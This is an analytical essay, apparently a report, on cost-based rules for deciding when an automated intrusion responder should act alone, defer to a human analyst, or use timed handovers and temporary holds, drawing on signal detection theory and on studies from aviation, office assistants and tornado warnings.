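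The company can calculate the same kind of ratio. Its analyst is preferable if a false shutdown costs at least 0.5% as much as an uncontained attack when review is instant, or 4.5% when review takes 15 minutes. Its actual ratio is 1%. The court results themselves don't transfer, since they come from interim data on one county and a simple scoring formula. (Llama 3, a language model, also demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge, but it is now an old model.)

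Part of the ambiguity comes from missing outcomes. Nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. The company has a similar problem after cutting the links to isolate a possible attack, because doing so may remove the evidence of whether the attack would have spread. Staged attacks avoid this problem because the company knows the right answer in advance.

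### Workload and queues

An analyst may review five alarms less accurately than one. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, therefore treat the reviewer's hit rate and false-positive rate as functions of w, the number of cases referred at once. For each case they calculate a referral index, the expected cost of the machine's best decision minus the expected cost of referring the case. For a given w, the machine refers the w cases with the highest indices. It then chooses the w with the lowest total cost.

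Suppose several alarms reach the company at once, each with the usual posterior of 8.7%, and reviews are instant. The analyst misses 5% of attacks when reviewing one alarm and two percentage points more for each additional alarm.

| Alarms reviewed at once | Miss rate | Total value of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $0.39m |
| 2 | 7% | $0.43m |
| 3 | 9% | $0.12m |
| 4 | 11% | −$0.53m |

The company should refer two alarms to the analyst and let the responder act on the rest. Considered alone, a third review would still prevent more loss than it caused, but it would make the analyst worse at reviewing the other two.

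Kaza and colleagues tested their method on people working under time pressure to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. They used one experiment to estimate how accuracy fell with workload. In a second, choosing referrals by the index significantly reduced costs compared with a policy that ignored the data on individual cases. The model assumes that the human's and the machine's observations are independent once the truth is known, so it would overvalue the analyst who misses the same things as the responder.

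Workload also adds waiting time, which Wang and Rachev (2026) model as a queue in *Operating Imperfect AI*. Each case sent to a person delays the cases behind it, and the cost of that delay is the "shadow price" of the person's time. They prove that the best policy refers fewer cases as the queue grows and more as the AI becomes less reliable. If too many cases arrive while the AI is unreliable, no policy can both maintain safety standards and keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

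The effect of a short queue can be large. If attacks come once every five years, reviewing a single alarm for 15 minutes is worth $0.09m. A second alarm that arrives at the same moment has to wait its turn and gets an answer after 30 minutes, and reviewing it loses $0.33m. The responder should therefore act on the second alarm even though the analyst should review the first. (This assumes that the two alarms are unrelated.)

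Random arrivals cause delays even when the analyst could keep up on average. An analyst whose reviews average 15 minutes can complete four an hour. If alarms arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, the average time from alarm to answer is 30 minutes at two alarms an hour and an hour at three. At four, the queue grows without limit. A company with 11 alarms a year will have this problem only during a wave of attacks or after a faulty software update.

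Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and then tires. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred all 125 actions to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of them. The best referral rate is below 100% because the simulation assumes fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of AI agents. But interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support the general idea, since people said that fatigue, time, trust and perceived risk all affected how closely they watched an agent.

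Too little work is also a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise automation lose the skills and awareness they need to intervene. If four of the company's analysts share the night rota equally, each will see a real attack about once in four years. These analysts are more likely to be out of practice than tired, and drills would help keep them in practice as well as measure their errors.

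### Value beyond accuracy

A human reviewer may be worth having even if their decisions are no better than the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues point to legal compliance and accountability, and the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that people have context and preferences that an agent lacks, and that people's idea of a correct result may change while they watch the agent work.

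The company should enter these benefits in different parts of the model. If the drills let the analyst telephone customers, m and f already reflect the benefit of context, and adding a bonus for it would count it twice. If customers or courts would punish a wrongful shutdown more severely because no person approved it, the extra penalty belongs in the cost of the machine's false shutdowns. Any remaining benefit of having a person decide, such as public trust, can be added to V as a fixed amount B per review.

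For the company, B would have to be about $2.9m per alarm, or $31m a year, to justify a 15-minute review. Anyone who objects to putting a price on accountability can instead treat human approval as a fixed requirement that costs $31m a year. The company may still decide to pay that, but it should know the amount.

The company should also check that approval delivers the benefit. A reviewer who lacks the time or evidence to disagree takes the blame without much control, as in some accidents with supervised air-defence systems. The company can get part of the benefit without delay if an executive takes responsibility for the rule in advance and an analyst investigates every isolation afterwards. That won't satisfy a law that requires a person to approve each action, or a customer who thinks a machine should never make such a decision alone.

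## Setting the alarm threshold

The calculations so far have used fixed error rates for the responder's alarm, which catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000. But a detector like this usually gives each event a score and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold, which the company can move. The best threshold depends on what the alarm triggers, since taking a region offline requires stronger evidence than waking an analyst.

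### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory treats a detector's evidence as a single number, here the responder's suspicion score. Attacks score higher on average than harmless events, but the two distributions of scores overlap. In the simplest version, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their averages is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The threshold is also called the criterion.

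The responder's two error rates are enough to calculate its sensitivity, d′. A false-positive rate of 0.001 puts the threshold 3.090 standard deviations above the average harmless event, and a hit rate of 0.95 puts it 1.645 standard deviations below the average attack. d′ is the sum of these two distances, about 4.74.

*Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lists two advantages of standard signal detection theory: it measures accuracy separately from bias, and it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together. But the standard theory assumes that every event is either signal or noise, which fits poorly when a hired security tester strays into systems the customer never agreed to have tested.

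Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-positive rate together. A plot of one against the other is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Four points on the responder's curve are:

| Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.0015 | 15 |
| 31 (current setting) | 0.95 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 4 |
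| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.00007 | 0.7 |

The first column is the likelihood ratio of an event that only just raises the alarm, which equals the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. The current alarm has a likelihood ratio of 950 averaged over all the events that trigger it, but its weakest alarms have a ratio of 31. After one of these weakest alarms, the probability of an attack is 0.3%, compared with 8.7% for alarms in general.

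### The best threshold for each use of the alarm

If the responder isolates the region at every alarm, an event should raise the alarm only when isolating costs less than ignoring it, which is when the odds of an attack exceed C/L. For an event with a likelihood ratio of ℓ, those odds are ℓp/(1 − p), so the best threshold is

ℓ* = (1 − p)/p × C/L

For the company this is 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100.

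Douer and Meyer (2018) give the general formula in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. In it, C becomes the cost of an alarm on a harmless event and L the benefit of an alarm on an attack. If the alarm only summons the analyst, both the cost and the benefit are smaller. A false alarm costs fC, or $0.1m, because the analyst approves one in ten. An alarm on a real attack saves (1 − m)(L − D), or $57.6m, because the analyst sometimes dismisses the attack and the intruders do damage during the review. The best threshold is then 9,999 × 0.1/57.6, or about 17. Adding $10,000 of staff time to each review would raise it only to 19.

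The current threshold of 31 suits neither use. This table gives the total yearly loss, including attacks that raise no alarm:

| Threshold | Responder isolates at every alarm | Analyst reviews every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $18.8m | $46.1m |
| 31 | $15.0m | $46.3m |
| 100 | $12.3m | $47.5m |

When each policy uses its best threshold, the loss from acting at once is about a quarter of the loss from waiting. The threshold matters far more for the automatic policy, because under the waiting policy the analyst filters out most false alarms anyway and nearly all of the loss comes from the delay.

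The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If attacks come once in ten years instead of once a year, the best threshold for automatic isolation rises tenfold, to 1,000. The yearly loss is then $2.5m, compared with $5.1m for human review at its own best threshold. With the alarm fixed at its current setting, waiting for review was the better choice at the same base rate. So a company that faces rarer attacks may do better to raise the threshold for automatic isolation than to add human review.

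That result relies on the far ends of two bell curves, where the company has almost no data. A false-positive rate of 0.00007 means one false alarm in about 15,000 events, or 18 months of traffic. The curves could also have the wrong shape. If nine of the ten yearly false alarms were overnight migrations that score just like attacks, raising the threshold from 31 to 100 would remove hardly any of them, and the yearly loss would rise from $15m to $17m instead of falling to $12m. The company should check what its highest-scoring harmless events were before it trusts a formula to move the threshold.

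### Comparing intrusion detectors by expected cost

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, built a method for tuning and comparing detectors on the same reasoning. Write h for the hit rate, α for the false-positive rate and K for the cost of ignoring an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per event is

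min{K(1 − h)p, (1 − α)(1 − p)} + min{Khp, α(1 − p)}

The first term covers events that raise no alarm, and the second covers alarms. In either case, the administrator can ignore the event or respond to it, and the formula uses whichever option costs less. The formula therefore allows for cases where the best policy is to do the opposite of what the detector recommends.

Their example uses traffic from a 1998 DARPA evaluation that simulated an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions in one day. They assumed K was 500. One detector did best at a setting that caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 15 of every 100,000 harmless sessions. The average cost per session was equivalent to 0.009 false alarms. Over the day, the total was equivalent to about 6,100 false alarms, compared with 21,500 with no detector.

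Nearly all of the 6,100 comes from the 12 intrusions that the detector missed, and only about 100 from false alarms. Axelsson argued that false alarms are what limits a detector, but that argument was about a security officer's attention, which the cost ratio here leaves out. The ratio treats the hundredth false alarm of the day as no worse than the first.

The best response changes at extreme base rates. With the same detector and cost ratio, the administrator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 7 in 1,000 are. Ulvila and Gaffney also reject the area under the ROC curve, which other researchers had proposed as a measure of a detector's worth, because a company runs its detector at one point on the curve. For the data centre, the area would mostly reflect false-positive rates of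 10% or 50%, which would mean thousands of false alarms a year.

### Two thresholds and a middle band

The company could isolate the region when the evidence is strong, ignore the event when the evidence is weak, and ask the analyst about cases in between.

The classical form of this idea is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs r, the machine should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − r. With two possible answers and r at 0.2, it declines when each answer has a probability between 20% and 80%. If r is 0.5 or more, it never declines between two answers, because a guess is at least as good.

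Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral. In the data centre, referring a false alarm is cheap and referring a real attack is very expensive. Writing o for the odds of an attack given the score, the company's three choices have these costs, relative to the probability that the event is harmless:

- Ignore: oL
- Isolate: C
- Refer: o[(1 − m)D + mL] + fC

Referring an event to the analyst is better than ignoring it when the odds of attack exceed fC/[(1 − m)(L − D)], and better than isolating when the odds are below (1 − f)C/[(1 − m)D + mL]. With a 15-minute review, the analyst should therefore see events with a probability of attack between 0.17% and 2.1%. The upper limit is the break-even posterior from the original comparison of acting and waiting, but the company now applies it to each event's score rather than to alarms as a group.

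Under this rule, the responder isolates the region about three times a year and the analyst reviews about 13 events. The yearly loss is $10.4m, compared with $12.3m for the best fully automatic setting. Having the analyst review only the doubtful alarms therefore saves $1.9m a year, even though the analyst is far too slow to review every alarm.

Delay harm D appears in both limits. As it grows, the lower limit rises, because a late isolation saves less, and the upper limit falls, because waiting costs more. The band closes completely when

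D = L(1 − f/(1 − m))

which for the company is $89.5m, the harm done in about 67 minutes.

| Review time | Ignore below | Isolate above | Reviews a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.11% | 15% | 21 | $6.4m |
| 5 minutes | 0.12% | 4.4% | 18 | $8.4m |
| 15 minutes | 0.17% | 2.1% | 13 | $10.4m |
| 30 minutes | 0.29% | 1.4% | 7 | $11.7m |
| 60 minutes | 0.77% | 1.0% | 1 | $12.3m |

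Most of the narrowing comes from lowering the upper threshold. A slow analyst can still usefully investigate weak suspicions, but the responder has to take over the strong ones. A company that times its reviews at five minutes and later finds they take half an hour should lower its upper threshold from 4.4% to 1.4%.

Published rules of this kind tend to leave out delay. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) choose the two thresholds to get the best results from a fixed budget of reviews. They assume a perfect reviewer and a calibrated score, meaning that 95% of cases with a score of 0.95 are positive. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, reviewing a case with score s adds, on average, the smaller of s and 1 − s to the number of correct cases, so the budget should go to the cases nearest 0.5. The data centre's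 band is far from 0.5 because a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false shutdown.

They also simulated 10,000 cases at 900 combinations of thresholds and found that the share of true positives depended on the lower threshold and hardly on the upper one. This follows from their assumptions, because a perfect reviewer and automatic acceptance both catch every real case above the lower threshold, so the upper threshold can affect only the false positives. When the analyst can make mistakes and the intrusion is spreading, the upper threshold also affects the losses from real attacks.

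A fixed band also does not account for the analyst being better at some kinds of case than others. "Learning to defer" does. As Muric and Minton recount, Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier together with a second function that decides when to abstain, and Mozannar and Sontag extended joint training to cases where a human expert takes over. Such a system could learn, for example, that the analyst recognises customers' migrations instantly but is poor at judging stolen credentials, and refer only the migrations, even when both have the same score. Verma and Nalisnick studied how to choose among several experts.

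Training such a system is difficult. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to do it efficiently for large problems. The data centre has a more basic problem, which is that it lacks the many examples of the analyst's decisions on real attacks that training requires. Until staged attacks supply them, its data can probably support only two thresholds and measured error rates.

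### The alarm and the analyst as one system

A detector and an analyst perform worse together when the vendor tunes the detector and the company trains the analyst separately. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed this by modelling an automatic alarm and the person who checks it as two noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually set the threshold that gives the alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own, but this doesn't give the best performance for the pair. The right threshold depends on how the person monitors and how busy they are.

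With the same evidence, the company's analyst should be much harder to convince when reviewing only the middle band than when reviewing every alarm. The analyst's error rates correspond to a d′ of 2.93. If the analyst reviews every alarm at a threshold of 17, about 6% of those alarms are real. Using the best criterion for that case, the analyst would miss 2.7% of attacks and approve 16% of false alarms. If the analyst sees only the middle band, about 1 case in 180 is real. With the best criterion for that case, the analyst would miss 14% of attacks and approve only 3% of false alarms.

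An analyst who kept the old error rates of 5% and 10% in the middle band would cost the company an extra $0.5m a year. The tendency to dismiss rare targets, which was expensive when 8.7% of alarms were real, is partly correct here. Once the analyst approves fewer false alarms, referring weak cases becomes cheaper, so the band's lower limit should fall from 0.17% to about 0.06%. The analyst then gets still weaker cases, which changes their best criterion again. The company has to adjust the limit and the criterion in turn until neither changes much.

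People adjust to an alarm's errors without being told to. Researchers call responding when an alarm sounds compliance, and trusting that all is well when it is silent reliance. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested both with student pilots who steered a cursor while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One alert produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another produced four false alarms for every miss. With the second, pilots complied less but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. However, about half of the aircraft were real conflicts, so the pilots had much more reason to keep checking than an analyst whose alarms are nearly all false.

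A three-level cockpit alert, with an extra warning for borderline cases, did no better overall than a simple one, so colour-coding alarms may not help analysts. The data centre's two thresholds are more likely to help because each triggers a different action, whereas every level of the cockpit alert prompted the same busy pilot to look.

Douer and Meyer measured how much a person contributes to such a system. Their responsibility score is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know the machine's classification. The formula is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the action, Y is the classification and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 if the classification fully determines the action and 1 if the two are independent.

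They applied the score to an autonomous weapon that classifies targets and an operator who makes the final decision. A rational operator uses a lenient criterion for deciding that something is a target after the machine reports one, and a strict criterion after it reports none. As the machine gets better, these criteria move further apart and the operator follows the machine more closely. In their main example, the operator's responsibility fell below 20% once the machine's sensitivity (d′) was more than twice the operator's, and it was close to zero at three times. When the two were equally sensitive, the operator's responsibility was about 40 to 60% if both were good and 60 to 80% if both were poor.

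At the data centre, an analyst who reviews every alarm at the current setting scores about 28%. No region goes offline without the analyst's approval, but knowing whether the alarm sounded already removes most of the uncertainty about whether a region will go offline.

The responsibility score can rise when the operator's priorities differ from those the machine is tuned for. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator but their criteria differed by a factor of more than ten, the operator's responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40 and 50%. An operator who weighs the outcomes differently has good reason to discount the output of even an excellent machine. A high score can therefore result from a badly tuned alarm. The model also gives the same score to a person in the loop and a person on the loop because it ignores time, which Douer and Meyer say future work should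 fix.

### Lead time and crying wolf

The threshold affects both whether and when an alarm goes off. A fire alarm that goes off only in thick smoke is seldom wrong, but it leaves little time to get out. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, modelled this trade-off between lead time and false alerts, including people's memory of how good earlier alerts were. She later wrote in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) that a model needs at least three elements: how often the hazard occurs and what it does, how people respond given the system's history, and how well they use the lead time.

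Accounting for lead time could easily change which threshold is best for the company. Raising the threshold from 31 to 100 saves $2.7m a year if the alarm still sounds at the same moment. But an intrusion's score probably climbs as the intrusion spreads, so the higher threshold would delay the alarm. At the start of the company's damage curve, an attack does more than $3m of harm a minute, so a delay of about 53 seconds would cancel the whole saving. Before changing the threshold, the company should measure this delay by replaying staged attacks at both settings.

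The best-known data on the other side of the trade-off come from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of lead time, which suggested that forecasters could not save lives simply by trading missed tornadoes for false alarms or the reverse. Even so, forecasters have since raised the threshold with no change in skill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons saw merit in the resulting drop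 in false alarms.

More notice isn't always better. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier findings that warning lead times of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decided that a tornado that hadn't arrived yet wasn't coming.

Casualty figures can't show whether people ignored the warnings, and surveys that asked them have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned residents within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. Yet the residents did not perceive the difference. Nearly 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency. The researchers urged caution about the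 result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, later found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action. An effect on behaviour is plausible, but its size is still unknown.

People may ignore an alarm that is often false. In Carnation, Washington, a siren that warns of a dam failure sounded falsely eight times in four years. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

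Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how a forecaster should set the warning threshold when false alarms make people less likely to comply. In the standard model, the forecaster warns whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. They added a compliance rate that falls as the threshold falls. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and users who were only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold rose from 1% to about 30%, which cut expected costs by more than half. This result assumed that confident forecasts were fairly common. For rare events and very intolerant users, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%, because those users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur.

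False alarms won't make the data centre's automatic responder less likely to act, but they can lead managers to switch it off. Suppose each false shutdown has a 1 in 20 chance of making managers put the analyst back in charge of every alarm for a year. A year of analyst review would cost the company about $34m more than automatic isolation, so this risk adds $1.7m to the expected cost of each false shutdown. The best threshold for automatic action then rises from 100 to about 270.

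## Choosing between immediate action, a temporary hold and a timed handover

Besides isolating the region or waiting for the analyst after an alarm, the data-centre company can give the analyst a time limit, slow the suspected attack during the review, or do both. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) developed a general model of such time limits in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* after a simple one failed in their own office.

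### A five-minute limit that failed

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. Each assistant learned from its user which decisions to make alone and which to refer to them. At first it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues waited in a meeting room, unsure whether to start. The researchers then added a rule that the assistant would decide for itself if the user had not answered within five minutes.

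Under this rule, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five-minute limit ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Two other failures were unrelated to the limit. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised badly from a few examples, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

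Response times explain part of the trouble. Users answered in five minutes on average at their desks but took an hour when contacted on a handheld device, and they took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If response times are exponentially distributed, as Scerri and colleagues assumed, 63% of answers from desks arrive within a five-minute limit, but only 8% of those from handhelds do.

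### Quality, response, waiting and buying time

Their model has four elements, and each has a counterpart in the data centre.

| Element | In the office | In the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | How well the user and the assistant each judge whether the user will attend | The error rates of the analyst and the responder, weighted by their costs |
| Response probability | The chance that the user answers by a given time | The distribution of review times |
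| Wait cost | Colleagues' wasted time | Delay harm |
| An action that buys time | Postponing the meeting | A temporary hold |

A strategy is a sequence of letters. A means the agent decides, and H means a human has control, with any time limit in brackets. A alone is immediate automatic action, and H alone is an open-ended wait for approval. H(5)A gives the person five minutes and then lets the agent decide. D is an action that allows more time for the decision, so H(5)DH(10)A gives the person five minutes, postpones the meeting, gives them ten more minutes and then lets the agent decide.

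For H(T)A, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)]dt + S(T)[Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that none has come by T. Q_H is the value of the human's decision, Q_A is the value of the agent's, and W is the wait cost. The integral covers answers that arrive by T, and the last term covers cases where the agent takes over.

Scerri and colleagues derive three lemmas from this model. Under Lemma 1, the agent should at some point take control back if the expected cost of further waiting ever exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If the person is equally likely to answer in every minute and the wait cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over control should leave control with the person indefinitely, even if the total cost of waiting could become large.

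Under Lemma 2, buying time is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than its own cost. In the worked example, it helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a person who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers will rarely use it. Lemma 3 shows that there is no universal limit on how often to buy time, since for every K, a strategy that does so exactly K times is best under some combination of wait costs, response probabilities and decision qualities.

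The model also explains why the time limit failed. H(5)A does well when the user and the assistant make decisions of similar quality, but very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as valuable. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a score of 14.8 to the assistant deciding alone, −277 to waiting indefinitely and 41.9 to asking with a well-chosen time limit. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking scored 14.6, the same as deciding alone.

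The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a planner that weighed these costs in each situation, and the assistants did not repeat any of the four serious mistakes. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one research group using its own software. For one task, closing the bidding for a presentation slot, three lines of code with a single well-chosen time limit did about as well as the planner, because the costs and response times hardly changed from week to week. A fixed limit can therefore work in a stable setting if someone calculates it.

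### When to stop waiting

To find the best time limit, the company can compare the value of one more minute of waiting with its cost. Let r be the response rate, the chance per minute that an unfinished review ends. For exponentially distributed reviews that average 15 minutes, r is 1/15. Compared with isolating the region at time t, an answer from the analyst at that moment is worth

G(t) = (1 − q)(1 − f)C − qm(L − D(t))

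This is the earlier value of an instant review, except that a dismissed attack now costs only the damage it has not yet done. Another minute of waiting brings an answer with probability r, so it is worth rG(t). It costs qD′(t), where D′(t) is the damage a real attack does per minute. The responder should keep waiting while

rG(t) > qD′(t)

With the company's figures, G starts at $0.39m, so a minute of waiting is worth about $26,000. Since 8.7% of alarms are real, waiting saves money only while a real attack does less than about $0.3m of damage a minute.

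On the curve that levels off, a real attack does $3.3m of damage in the first minute, 11 times too much to justify waiting. The damage rate does not fall far enough to justify waiting until minute 53, when 83% of the damage is already done. The expected loss therefore rises with the time limit at first and falls later, so the best choice is either acting at once or waiting throughout, never a time limit in between. At one attack in 10,000 events, acting at once costs $0.91m per alarm, a ten-minute limit $2.5m and waiting throughout $3.27m. At one in 100,000, the order reverses, with waiting throughout costing $0.44m, a ten-minute limit $0.77m and acting at once $0.99m.

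On the doubling curve, a real attack does only $14,000 of damage in the first minute, and the damage rate reaches $300,000 a minute after about 22 minutes. The responder should wait until then and isolate the region if the analyst has not answered.

| Time limit on the doubling curve | Expected loss per alarm |
|---|---|
| None: isolate at once | $0.91m |
| 5 minutes | $0.81m |
| 15 minutes | $0.70m |
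| 22 minutes | $0.68m |
| 30 minutes | $0.70m |
| 40 minutes | $0.83m |
| Wait throughout | $1.08m |

Any limit between 15 and 30 minutes costs at most $0.03m more than the minimum, so the company does not need to know its damage curve precisely, though it does need to know that damage accelerates.

If all the harm comes at a hard deadline, the time limit should expire just before it, leaving enough time to cut the links. Delay can also suddenly become harmful in office work. In part of their model, Wang and colleagues apply no penalty for an unanswered question until the agent has finished everything it can do without the answer, and then penalize each further period of delay. Intrusions have no such penalty-free period, because intruders keep working while the question is unanswered.

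Even if damage is steady, a finite limit on waiting can also be best when the analyst becomes less likely to answer as the wait goes on. Suppose a real attack does $0.2m of damage a minute. On four nights in five the analyst answers in five minutes on average, and on the fifth they sleep through the call. After 13 minutes without an answer, the probability that the analyst is awake has fallen from 80% to about 22%, and the responder should act. If the analyst were certainly awake, the responder should keep waiting.

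*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013), a paper on decision support, calls the cost side of the rule the expected cost of delayed action. It defines this as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action at a later time, given the same evidence. The paper describes how a system called Vista used this quantity to decide which possible faults to display first. An analyst with two open alarms could likewise start with the one whose expected damage is growing faster.

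### Engine failure at the decision speed

Pilots face this problem with much less time when an engine fails during takeoff. They should stop if the plane is below a speed called V1, which depends on its weight, the runway and the weather. Above V1, the plane can no longer stop before the end of the runway, so they should continue the takeoff and land later. Near V1, they have one or two seconds to notice the warning, interpret it, decide and act.

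Inagaki modelled this choice in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998). He cites statistics that crews abandon one takeoff in 3,000 and that one in 1,000 of these abandoned takeoffs ends in a runway overrun. In 58% of the overruns, the crew began to stop above V1. Continuing the takeoff, or stopping with the correct technique, could have prevented 80% of the overruns.

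His model makes five assumptions:

1. The engine-failure warning is sometimes false.
2. A human pilot always takes some time to respond.
3. The pilot may believe a false warning or disbelieve a true one.
4. A pilot who can't tell whether the warning is true follows either a trustful policy, which assumes that the engine has failed, or a distrustful one, which assumes that it is working.
5. Wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

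Inagaki then compares the expected loss under the automated system with the expected loss under each kind of pilot. If the warning comes at a speed far below V1, the distrustful pilot does best and the machine does no better than the trustful pilot, so the pilot should decide. Closer to V1, the ranking depends on the particular losses and probabilities. If the warning comes so late that neither pilot nor machine could begin stopping by V1, the machine has the lowest expected loss. Pilots do worse in that case because the engine failed before V1 and they may not realise it is already too late to stop.

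In this last case, the machine never abandons the takeoff; it only prevents a hurried pilot from doing so. The proof therefore supports giving the machine authority to continue with the safer default, which pilots would find much easier to accept than a machine that brakes on its own. Isolating a region is closer to abandoning the takeoff than to continuing it, so the company cannot apply the conclusion without doing its own calculations.

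In a later journal paper, Inagaki argues that conventional warnings are part of the problem. An "Engine failure" warning can mean stop or go, depending on the speed, and the pilot has to work out which. If the display showed "Go" or "Abort" and it was too late to stop, a pilot in the model would do as well as the machine. But if the machine could still begin stopping in time and the pilot could not, the better choice would still depend on the situation.

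Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested the displays and found that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But according to Inagaki's later account, people given only better displays were still less accurate than an arrangement that passed authority between person and machine. For the company, "Isolate now" would be a clearer alert than "intrusion, high confidence", but it would not help while the analyst is asleep.

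The chapter also reports an experiment closer to the data centre example. Thirty students ran a simulated heating plant in which pipes sometimes leaked or broke. In one mode the computer could only give warnings and suggestions, and in the other it could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down by itself. There were far more accidents when only the students could act. Automation also lost less fluid when a pipe broke completely, but people were better at avoiding unnecessary shutdowns and handled small leaks more efficiently. For urgent cases, Inagaki suggests a level of automation between levels 6 and 7, in which the computer announces what it is about to do, so that the operator isn't surprised, and then does it without offering a veto.

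Inagaki (1995) reached the same general conclusion in an earlier analysis of industrial plants, *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*. If safety is at stake, responsibility should move between person and computer as the situation changes.

### Adding a temporary hold

So far the responder has had only one action available, a drastic one. Suppose it can also severely restrict traffic between regions and block newly created accounts while the analyst investigates. This hold costs $0.1m when the alarm is false and prevents 90% of the harm from delay when it is real.

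The best response depends on the odds of an attack after the alarm, o. Using the curve that levels off and a 15-minute review, the company's four options have these costs in millions of dollars, relative to the probability that the alarm is false:

- Isolate at once: 1
- Hold and review: 0.1 + 0.1 + o(0.95 × 3.93 + 5) = 0.2 + 8.74o
- Review without a hold: 0.1 + o(0.95 × 39.3 + 5) = 0.1 + 42.4o
- Ignore the alarm: 100o

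The hold adds 0.1 to the cost of a review and cuts the delay harm from 39.3 to 3.93. The other terms are the same as in the earlier comparison of ignoring, isolating and referring an event.

Isolating and holding cost the same when o is 0.8/8.74, or 0.0916. Holding and plain review cost the same when o is 0.1/33.6, or 0.00297. Plain review and ignoring the alarm cost the same when o is 0.1/57.6, or 0.00174. Dividing each value of o by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 950 gives the base rates below.

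| Base rate | Average time between attacks | Posterior after an alarm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,400 | Up to a year | Above 8.4% | Isolate at once |
| 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 320,000 | 1 to 32 years | 0.30% to 8.4% | Hold and review |
| 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 550,000 | 32 to 55 years | 0.17% to 0.30% | Review without a hold |
| Below 1 in 550,000 | More than 55 years | Below 0.17% | Ignore the alarm |

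Calculating the yearly losses separately confirms the ranges. As before, they leave out attacks that raise no alarm.

| Base rate | Isolate | Hold and review | Review only | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10.0m | $85.0m | $404m | $950m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10.0m | $10.3m | $41.3m | $95.0m |
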